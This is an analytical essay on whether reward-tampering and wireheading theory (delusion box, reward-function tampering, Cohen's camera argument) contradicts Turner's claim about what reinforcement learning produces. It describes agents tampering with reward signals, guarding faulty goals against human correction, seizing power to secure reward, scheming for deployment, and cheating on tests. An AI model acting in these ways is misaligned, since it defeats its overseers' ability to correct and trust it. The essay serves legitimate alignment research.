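# Do wireheading and reward-tampering results refute "Reward is not the optimization target"?

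## What Turner's post claims about reward and trained policies

In reinforcement learning, a trainer scores an artificial system's behaviour with numbers, called rewards, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on the web forum LessWrong, Alex Turner argued that systems trained this way need not come to pursue reward at all. This appears to conflict with the work of theorists who study ideal agents. They have argued that a perfect maximizer of reward will, given the chance, take control of its own reward signal and neglect its intended task, which is called wireheading or, more recently, reward tampering.

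Whether they conflict depends on what exactly Turner claimed, and that is hard to judge without knowing what reward does during training.

### How reward changes a policy

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard reinforcement learning textbook, illustrates the setup with an office robot that collects empty soda cans. At each step, the robot's state is either battery high or battery low, and its possible actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. It earns a reward of +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called weights. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, often with later rewards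 counting for less. A robot that collects two cans and then lets its battery die has a return of −1.

Sutton and Barto say that the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward, and that it "always learns to maximize its reward". Under their "reward hypothesis", everything people mean by goals amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some number that the agent receives. Turner thinks that they, like many others, have the wrong picture of what training produces.

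The training procedure itself is simpler than the language around it. Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, and the classic one is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) set out in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In modern notation, each action the policy takes changes its weights by

Δθ = α · (Gₜ − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action the policy took there, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to that action. All the weights together are written θ, and Δθ is the change to them. The last factor, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable in that state. Gₜ is the return that followed, b is a baseline such as the average return, and α is a small positive step size. The update makes the action more likely in that state if the return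 was above the baseline and less likely if it was below, and the size of the update scales with the difference.

PPO, a later method widely used on language models, keeps this core and limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is often the whole answer, and the reward typically comes from a second model that scores the answer.

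Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier on the update. The policy takes the state as input, and in the usual setup it never receives the reward. A reward that the policy never reaches, such as one behind a door it never opens, has no effect on the weights, however large it is.

Williams describes a learner simple enough to work through by hand. It has no inputs and one adjustable number p, its probability of outputting 1 rather than 0. After each trial, p changes by ρ·r·(y − p), where y is the output, r is the reward and ρ is a step size. If p starts at 0.5, ρ is 0.1, and the trainer gives a reward of 1 for output 1 and 0 for output 0, then p rises to 0.55 the first time the learner outputs 1 and to 0.595 the second time. In the long run, the learner outputs 1 almost always. It then gets about as much reward as it can, but a single probability can't represent a desire for reward. If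 someone froze p and then moved the reward to output 0, the learner would keep outputting 1 and get no reward for it.

Here, the learner and its update rule respond to reward as a combined system. Williams describes that system's objective as searching all possible weights for the point where expected reward is highest, and proved that the average REINFORCE update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. So reward is, in a valid sense, the target of the training process. Whether the trained policy also aims at reward when it acts is a separate question.

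Some disputes about Turner's essay may be misunderstandings on this point. In the comments, Turner recounts a disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and another commenter suggests that Bengio perhaps meant only that the training procedure searches for high-reward policies. Turner rejects this reading. By Turner's account, Bengio predicted that the trained policies would themselves maximize reward, even outside the situations they trained on, though Bengio later seemed to soften the claim. If that account is right, some people do hold the view Turner attacks.

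### From pizza to the reward button

Turner denies that training tends to produce "reward optimizers". The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that "not only gets lots of reward" but also "reliably makes choices like 'reward but no task completion'" when the alternative is "task completion but no reward". If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Because the definition depends only on behaviour, the agent need not explicitly represent reward or contain any procedure that searches for it.

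Turner's example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends, and whose first bite triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment, which identifies the earlier thoughts and decisions that led to the reward, makes those thoughts more likely to recur in similar situations. They might include the thought that it will be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, or that there is a slice within reach to bite. None of these thoughts is about reward. The evening leaves the person slightly more disposed to visit pizza shops with friends, which is different from wanting reward.

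On Turner's account, how reward changes an agent depends on what the agent was thinking when the reward arrived. If the diner had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and enough repetitions might produce someone who acts for the sake of reward. Turner explicitly calls this a path to wireheading.

Turner originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew this in November 2022 because it is not true of policy gradients in general. The gradient changes whichever weights would make the action more probable, and some of those may have contributed nothing to choosing it. Turner's revised, weaker claim is that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. Turner also concedes that training could turn a mere prediction of reward into a new motive,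 but replies that this is only one of many ways an agent's values could develop. That may be so, but it is a judgement about likelihood that does not follow from the policy gradient formula.

Turner's next example is a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater". The robot's training has strengthened habits such as grabbing trash when it comes into view. Suppose the robot becomes smart enough to work out, correctly, that pressing the button triggers an update, and it considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would make it more inclined to press the button, but Turner sees no reason for it to want that. Its past updates have strengthened thoughts about trash, and nothing in its training has made "this will cause an update" a reason to act.

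Sutton and Barto's textbook framework excludes this situation by definition. It treats the computation of reward as part of the environment because that computation defines the agent's task, and so must lie "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Turner puts the button within the robot's reach and argues that the robot would still leave it alone.

Turner goes further and argues that the robot would have a reason to avoid pressing the button. A robot that cares about clearing trash can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about button-pressing instead, and that it would then stop clearing trash. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, since most goals are less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing them. Turner thinks this is why most people do not wirehead. Someone who cares about their dog, for example, can foresee that wireheading would make them stop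 caring about it.

This part of the argument assumes that the robot already has a goal, understands how training would change it, and has not pressed the button by accident beforehand. Turner acknowledges that if the robot does hit the button by accident early in training, the update will make it more likely to do so again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences. That is sensible advice for a trainer, but it makes the conclusion depend on how the training goes. Turner also includes a caveat from Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, that a capable system might well seize the button, if only to stop anyone from using it to change its values. Pope classes that as power-seeking because the system would be protecting its existing goals, so seizing the button would not by itself show that the system wants reward.

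Some theorems seem to contradict Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target, but they hold only if the learner takes account of every state and action. They guarantee that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement learning algorithm arrives at the policy with the highest possible return. If pressing the button yields the highest return, that policy presses the button. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and passes value backwards from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. If taking cocaine were rewarding enough, an agent using this method would eventually cross the world to get some. But a real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself, so in practice a policy learns from what it happens to do.

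Turner's answer to another objection is less complete. The objection is that training selects for policies that earn high reward, so it should also select for policies that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim for it. Turner also argues that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours policies that seek reward, the goal, or red things. This argument works as long as the three coincide. If the trainer sometimes rewards a botched job, a policy that aims for reward will outscore one that aims to do the job well.

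### Three claims and a title

On September 18, 2023, more than a year after publication, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. "Model-free" means that the training method does not build or use a model of the world to plan ahead. The body of the essay had a broader scope. Turner had looked at a few model-based setups and thought that the main lessons carried over, though the choice of method could affect which values an agent ends up with. Turner also acknowledged in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model, which is trained on a large amount of text before it receives any reward, makes a difference in ways Turner had not analysed, and has since dropped one argument for this reason.

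Within that scope, the essay makes three claims that are easy to run together:

(a) Reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent pursues.

(b) A reward function is not a statement of goals. It is a schedule for strengthening and weakening behaviour.

(c) Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not, in fact, come to value reward intrinsically and primarily.

Turner's 2022 post lists only (b) and (c) as numbered claims. The definitional claim appears throughout the post, and in a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner says he should have listed it separately.

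Claim (a) is that reinforcement learning need not produce a policy that pursues reward. One example of a policy that doesn't is enough to establish this, and Williams's one-number learner is arguably such an example. To refute the claim, somebody would have to show that every policy reinforcement learning could produce pursues reward. Finding models that do pursue reward, however many, would not be enough. If "reinforcement learning agent" is defined as something that maximizes reward, as the textbook comes close to doing, then it is an open question whether REINFORCE ever produces one. Olli Järviniemi defended *Reward is not the optimization target* on this ground in a LessWrong review, calling the view that trained agents optimize reward "a highly non-trivial claim that needs to be argued for". Järviniemi later added that reward-seeking behaviour is fully compatible with the point, and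 that some forms of it are very likely.

Claim (b) is about how to interpret the reward numbers. In reward shaping, designers give small rewards for intermediate steps that nobody values for their own sake. Turner cites this practice as the most prominent exception to the view that rewards express what the designer ultimately wants. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They conclude that designers should reward only the real goal, whereas Turner would have designers ask which habits each reward will build. De Font Reaulx makes a similar distinction for natural agents, describing two opposing demands on reward, that it provide update signals and that it be what the agent is trying to achieve.

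A realistic training method would count against (b) if it used reward to rank outcomes, including outcomes that never came up in training. REINFORCE does not do this. Two reward functions that agree about everything the policy does during training will produce the same updates, however much they disagree about the rest. By contrast, a system that searches through possible futures for the one with the most predicted reward does use reward to rank its options. Turner therefore makes (b) conditional, saying that it should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates.

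Only (c) is a forecast, and experiments can refute it. They would do so by finding a policy that came out of ordinary policy-gradient training and reliably chose reward without the task over the task without reward. Because (c) says "primarily", evidence of a mild taste for reward would not refute it, and would confirm Turner's expectation that intelligent agents have some weaker, secondary attachment to reward. The word "intrinsically" makes (c) harder to test. Turner defines a reward optimizer only by its choices, and an agent might choose bare reward as a means to something else, such as keeping further training from altering its goals. That agent would fit the definition without valuing reward for its own sake. To refute (c) as worded, an experimenter would need evidence of why the model made its choice as well as which choice it made.

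Everyday usage adds to the confusion. One commenter on the 2025 follow-up says an AI wants "to get reward" if it does whatever would make the untampered reward function give a higher value. A model that cheats on a programming test wants reward in that sense, but its cheating doesn't show that it would give up the task for the reward signal alone. Turner's 2025 piece relies heavily on this distinction.

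The title can also be read much more broadly, as claiming that no reinforcement learning agent ever optimizes reward. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and Turner gives one. AIXI, an idealized and uncomputable agent that plans over every computable environment to maximize expected reward, "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", barring something like a constant reward function. Turner objects that nobody has shown that real training approaches AIXI in the limit, but grants that reward can be an agent's optimization target and that some training method might reliably produce such agents. A proof that an ideal reward maximizer will tamper with its reward therefore contradicts the title if it is read as a universal law, but Turner had already conceded this point about AIXI in the essay.

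## What the delusion box and reward-tampering results prove

AIXI, the agent that Turner agrees would wirehead, is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of a perfect reinforcement learner. Maximizing expected reward is part of its formula, as Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019), so it has that goal before it has any experience. It then learns which world it is in and how to get reward there. A neural network trained with REINFORCE has no such formula, and this difference matters for all the results below.

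### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what an agent like AIXI would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. The agent treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes in actions and returns observations. It starts with a prior probability for each possible program (AIXI gives shorter programs more weight) and rules out those that fail to reproduce what it has seen. It then works out the rewards each available action would lead to under every remaining program, assuming it also chooses well afterwards, and takes the action with the highest expected total. No computer could run this calculation, but Ring and Orseau use such an agent to study the limits of computable ones because only an uncomputable agent is sure to find the best strategy.

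The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 as part of its observations. The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program, which the box applies to the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1.

Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 is that the agent will do this. Their argument compares the reward that the agent expects with and without the box. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 whenever the box exists, so it expects at least P. If it doesn't try, it expects r if the box exists and at most 1 if there is no box, which comes to at most P·r + (1 − P). Using the box is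 therefore better once

P > P·r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is more than about 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%. These thresholds are conservative because they allow for the possibility that honest work would earn full reward if there is no box. If honest work earned the same reward either way, the agent would switch as soon as its probability that the box exists exceeded that reward. Unless honest work already earns the maximum, the agent will give it up once it is confident enough that the box exists.

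The agent doesn't know at first that its actions can program a box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument requires. Turner objects to a similar assumption in the convergence theorems, but exploration plays a different role here. It changes the AIXI-like agent's beliefs, and the agent then acts on a goal it already had. Under a policy-gradient method, exploration changes the weights and, with them, whatever goals the policy has.

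Agents that don't care about reward can also end up using the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which counts its goal as achieved when it receives certain observations, programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success, if this is quicker than actually achieving the goal. Their prediction-seeking agent, which tries to guess its next observation correctly, has the box output something easy to predict. Only their knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself.

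The goal-seeker's behaviour is a reason for caution about Turner's example of the trash-collecting robot. A robot with no interest in reward might still fool itself if it cares about seeing a clean floor. Turner assumes the robot cares about the trash itself.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise describes the arguments as "not complete proofs though they are written formally". The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent has the largest gap, because it covers only an ideal version that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau merely expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds conditions under which such an agent may prefer the real world, for example that the box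 can't generate random observations, which might keep the agent surprised forever. Statement 1 is better supported. It needs only the short calculation above and is hard to dispute if one grants that the agent maximizes reward and believes in the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. An agent that gets full reward from the box at every step can lose that reward only by losing its code. They therefore argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

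### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent could interfere with its reward. Reward function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, or the human feedback that trains that program. RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function) leaves the program alone and feeds it misleading information. The delusion box does this, and so would a self-driving car that exploited a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination.

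They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, which map what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. If one arrow runs from an action to the reward function and another from the reward function to a later reward, the agent may be able to get more reward by changing the function. If no path of arrows leads from an action through the reward function to a reward, the agent can't gain anything that way.

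In the paper's terms, an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Claim 1 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, and Claim 6 is that it may have one to tamper with the function's inputs. Claim 1 does not apply to an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

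Both claims include the word "may" because a diagram can prove only that an incentive is absent. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, though in a particular case it may not. Everitt and colleagues use an example to show that an agent can benefit from tampering.

In a small grid world, an agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. The designers intend it to receive +1 per step for each diamond there and −1 for each rock, so the highest intended reward is 1 per step. But the reward function starts with these two values swapped. Walking past a user corrects both values, and the agent can also flip the sign of either value by stepping on a tile. An agent that maximizes observed reward makes both values +1 and pushes all three objects into the goal area. It then receives 3 per step, while the intended function would give it −1.

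A variant of the grid illustrates input tampering. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and it can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fakes and then going to the goal area, where the reward function counts them as real.

These examples show that tampering can be the best strategy for a reward maximizer. They don't show that a trained network would adopt it, and Everitt and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They write in a footnote that, in their terminology, "any agent that optimizes a (cumulative) reward signal is an RL agent", so their analysis doesn't cover a policy that came out of reinforcement learning but pursues something else. They also say that their focus is "solely on outer alignment", which concerns whether the training process has a good objective. Turner's forecast is about inner alignment,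 which concerns whether the trained model adopts that objective.

Their definition of an instrumental goal is easy to misread for the same reason. It depends only on what the agent can do and what would raise its reward. Taken literally, it makes pressing the button an instrumental goal for Turner's robot, even if the robot has no inclination to press it.

### Agents that protect the reward function they have

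Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can maximize a reward function without having a reason to change it. The standard agent in their analysis adds up the rewards it will receive, whatever function produces them. An agent using "current-RF optimization" instead scores imagined futures with the reward function it has now. If that function rewards only diamonds, a future in which an altered function rewards rocks gets a low score. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

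If the reward function changes later, the agent's later actions will serve a different goal from its earlier ones. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI). A "TI-considering" agent takes TI into account when it plans. According to Claim 2, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, so it has no instrumental goal to influence that function, according to Claim 3.

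Both claims assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the world and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. Claim 2 also assumes that the function carries no information about what will happen next. These assumptions can fail, for example if an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

In the grid with the faulty reward function, the three designs lead to different behaviour:

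| Agent | What it does | Observed reward per step | Value by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes observed reward | Makes both values +1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current-RF, TI-considering | Avoids the user and the tiles, delivers both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-RF, TI-ignoring | Lets the user correct the function, delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent judges a change of goals by its current goals, much as Turner says the trash robot would. The grid also shows the drawback of this reasoning, because the agent protects a faulty goal as firmly as a good one and so avoids the user who would correct it. This is close to Pope's caveat about a system that seizes the button.

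Everitt and colleagues built this property into their agents, whereas Turner expects ordinary training to produce something like it. Claim 2 shows that the idea is coherent, because an agent can understand exactly how to alter its reward function and still have no reason to do so, given its present goals. But it isn't evidence that ordinary training will produce such agents.

Current-RF optimization doesn't prevent input tampering. If the current reward function scores what the agent sees, fake diamonds still raise the score. Everitt and colleagues discuss one remedy, taken from Hibbard, which is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that remembers sticking on the fakes will not believe they are diamonds. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs accurately.

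### Learning where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how an advanced agent would find out what its reward depends on. Their idealized agent learns about its goal from observations, but it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a reward to signal that they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

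The main example in Cohen et al. is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: the distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model and sets out to control what the camera sees.

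*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* described the same ambiguity three years earlier, in 2019. It contrasts a hypothesis that predicts the reward an operator gives with one that predicts the reward the computer stores. Both can predict equally well as long as nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory.

The 2022 argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen explains most of them in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and the last appears in a summary by Cohen and Hutter that The Decoder published:

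1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of gathering information.
3. It doesn't start out with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. It is possible for the agent to gain enough power to secure its reward.
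6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment with the paper. The last two make the result dangerous, because the agent can always use more energy to protect its camera, so it would compete with people for all of it.

Cohen doesn't present these assumptions as certain. A chess program would probably violate assumption 3, since "reward comes from winning at chess" is much simpler than any theory about a computer on Earth. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate assumption 2.

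One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent, during training, that putting paper in front of the camera doesn't count. Cohen replies that if the operators press a button to mark those rewards as invalid, the agent can adopt a new proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. But Cohen concedes that enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to take seriously.

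Turner's argument contradicts assumption 1 as Cohen understands it. In the interview, Cohen describes the origin of reward as "the origin of that which you're trying to maximize". But an agent can know where reward comes from without trying to maximize it. Turner's robot knows what its button does. It wouldn't need to run the experiment with the paper, because nothing it wants depends on the result. Without the premise that the agent tries to maximize reward, the other assumptions don't lead to wireheading.

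Cohen offers a reason to accept the premise. To do well, an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to guess quickly what earns reward in each game, test its guesses, and then use what it has learned. Cohen thinks some difficult and economically valuable tasks are like this. So the argument is more substantial than Turner suggests when, in a comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*, he describes the paper's position as "policies will maximize some kind of reward because that's the point of RL".

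Still, the video game example doesn't settle the matter, because a player can use the score to work out what counts as winning without wanting to win by editing it. The example also requires an agent that sees its rewards as it plays. A policy in the usual policy-gradient setup doesn't see them, so if it happened to hold paper in front of the camera, it would not find out which hypothesis was true.

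### Why Turner can accept the results

Ring and Orseau write reward maximization into their agent's utility function. Everitt and colleagues include it in their definition of a reinforcement learning agent, and Cohen and colleagues assume it when they have the agent investigate reward to get more of it. Their results describe what a capable agent will do, or may have reason to do, if it maximizes reward. Turner disputes that trained policies maximize reward, so these results are compatible with Turner's forecast.

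This is how Turner treats AIXI, whose wireheading the essay calls "not practically relevant to alignment". AIXI is built to maximize reward, and Turner knows of no real training that approaches it, or even AIXI-tl, a version with limited computing time and program length. Ring and Orseau's reason for studying uncomputable agents doesn't answer this objection. A policy that pursues something other than reward need not move towards AIXI as it becomes more capable, even if AIXI marks the limit of how well any agent could maximize reward.

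Turner concludes that any reasoning based on the premise of reward optimization is "suspect until otherwise supported". The formal results can't provide that support because they assume the same premise. It would have to come from an argument about what training produces, or from experiments on trained models.

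## Whether training produces policies that maximize reward

The formal results would apply to trained policies if training reliably produced reward maximizers. Turner's critics have given several arguments that it does. The oldest relies on theorems about what reinforcement learning converges to if it runs for long enough.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Value iteration, the method in Turner's cocaine example, works from a complete map of the environment. It gives every state an arbitrary starting value and then sweeps through the states again and again, replacing each value with that of the best action available there:

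V(s) ← maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, E averages over the possible next states, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge to the correct ones whatever their starting values. Choosing the best action by those values gives the highest possible return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth about 35 now. If that reward comes from pressing a button, and nothing else is worth as much, the policy will head for the button without ever having pressed it.

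A real robot has no such map. Q-learning estimates a similar table from experience, with an entry for every action in every state. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning converges if the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often. As Turner objects, no real robot would survive trying every action in every state even once.

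So the guarantee fails, but a learner doesn't have to try everything to find the button. It only has to try the button.

### One press of the button

Suppose a policy can either do the task, for a reward of 1, or press the button, for a reward of 10. It has a score for each action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the odds of one action over the other are e raised to the difference in their scores. At first it presses the button with probability one in a million. The trainer uses REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed baseline of 1.

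When the policy does the task, its reward equals the baseline, so training doesn't change it. If the chance of a press is 10⁻⁶ in each episode, the chance of at least one press in 10,000 episodes is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. About 99% of training runs therefore leave the policy unchanged, even though the best policy would get ten times as much reward.

In the remaining run, the press earns 9 more than the baseline. REINFORCE raises the button's score by about 0.9 and lowers the task's score by the same amount, which multiplies the odds of pressing by e^1.8, or about 6. The policy then presses only six times in a million episodes, but its next press comes much sooner than the first did. After eight presses, it presses more than half the time. Reaching that point takes about 1.2 million episodes on average, a million of which are spent waiting for the first press. A larger reward would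 not make the first press come sooner.

Whether the policy learns to press the button depends mostly on how likely it was to press it at the start and how long training lasts. Even if it does learn to press it, it has only acquired a habit, like Williams's one-number learner.

Turner also thinks that a capable agent might deliberately avoid exploring. In a comment, he imagines an agent trained to collect raspberries, for a reward of 1 each, that now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries instead, it can stay out of the maze and avoid the update that would change it. Another commenter replied that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. The commenter expected this of EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans ahead. But EfficientZero chooses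 its moves by predicted reward, and the dispute is about whether ordinary training produces agents that do so.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a rare action has to succeed before training picks it up. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but in some games only a hammer works, so after the key has failed twice it is better to switch to the hammer. They controlled how often the example games showed this switch. They then applied GRPO, a relative of PPO that has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group.

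When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the examples, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. The best predictor of learning was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch with about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance with about 80.

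This supports Turner's view that policies often miss rewards they rarely encounter. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch. Runs that learned it also tended to apply it to all nine kinds of obstacle tested. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The puzzles offered no way to tamper with reward, but if tampering spreads in the same way, keeping a policy away from one button may not help much once it has learned to press others.

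### Does selecting for reward select for wanting it?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Turner's essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to favour it. In his view, the policy doesn't need to discover anything unusual for this to happen, because graders make mistakes even in ordinary training, so the action that earns the most reward isn't always the one that completes the task.

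This is a good answer to Turner's example of the red goal, where selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. Turner replied that explaining why a policy would score well doesn't explain how the updates would build it. A policy that learns to leave a maze has to distinguish exits from walls, so the updates will build features for this. It doesn't have to represent where in the computer its reward is stored. The reply works for the maze, but less well for a grader that makes mistakes, because a policy probably has to represent something about what the grader accepts to exploit those mistakes across many tasks.

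Christiano also disputed Turner's analogy with evolution. He thinks that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. Turner needs only one counterexample to refute the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that want it, but one counterexample is little evidence of how often training will produce such agents.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent might come to want either or both. If it comes to want task completion, and understands its own training by the time the two no longer coincide, it could act to protect that goal. This is a plausible way for Turner to be right, but it requires the agent to acquire its goal before it meets many grading mistakes.

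*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a LessWrong essay from December 2025, treats the question more systematically. In its terms, a motivation gains influence over a policy if the behaviour it causes earns reward. Take a coding model that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that scores its answers. At least three types of motivation could earn the maximum:

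- A reward-seeker does whatever it expects to earn reward.
- A schemer has some long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and earns reward so that developers will deploy it.
- A "kludge" combines narrower drives, such as passing tests (even wrong ones) and pleasing the scoring model, with each active where it pays.

On this account, selection for reward doesn't single out reward-seekers. It works against the motivation developers intended, because grading is flawed and an honest model therefore gets less reward than it could. Which of the other motivations training produces depends on what the essay calls priors, meaning everything other than reward that makes some motivations more likely. A single general aim may be simpler to represent than a collection of drives, but the collection may be faster to use. The result also depends on what the model tries during training. Many current models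 probably finish training without adopting some cheats that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this dependence "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine the solution it learns. The two-button policy above is a simple example, since one early press makes all the later ones more likely.

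### Language models already know about reward

In 2022, Turner argued that reward was unlikely to become a policy's main goal. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so reward-seeking would have to appear early in training to become dominant. But early in training, a policy wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

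Turner withdrew this argument in December 2025. A language model learns from its training text what reward is, and what it means to optimize for it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur from the first episode, and training can strengthen them. In the two-action example, this is like starting with a higher probability of pressing. If that probability were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the policy would take only about 1,200 episodes on average to start pressing more than half the time. The chance that it never pressed in 10,000 episodes would be below one in 20,000.

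Turner now considers reward optimization likelier than he did in 2022, for at least three reasons:

1. Models may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward. A model that comes to think of itself as a smart AI may then act the part.
2. Getting a model to adopt a chosen priority has turned out to be much easier than he expected, and that priority could be reward. A developer might only have to tell it to pursue reward, or could train it to.
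3. Models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so by the reasoning of his original essay, training can reinforce any tendency to seek it.

The second reason has little bearing on what ordinary training produces, because it concerns developers who set out to make a reward optimizer. The first and third are relevant, and the third removes one of the main obstacles that the 2022 essay relied on. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer.

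Turner's trash robot illustrates that an agent can know about reward without wanting it. But one commenter on the original essay noted that if capable agents will often pursue reward as a means to other things, it is more plausible that some will pursue it for its own sake. In people, at least, these two kinds of motivation are not sharply distinct. *The behavioral selection model* describes one way an agent could come to pursue reward for its own sake. A schemer that does nothing in training except earn reward might gradually lose the circuitry for its original aim, because that circuitry goes unused.

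### Methods that plan

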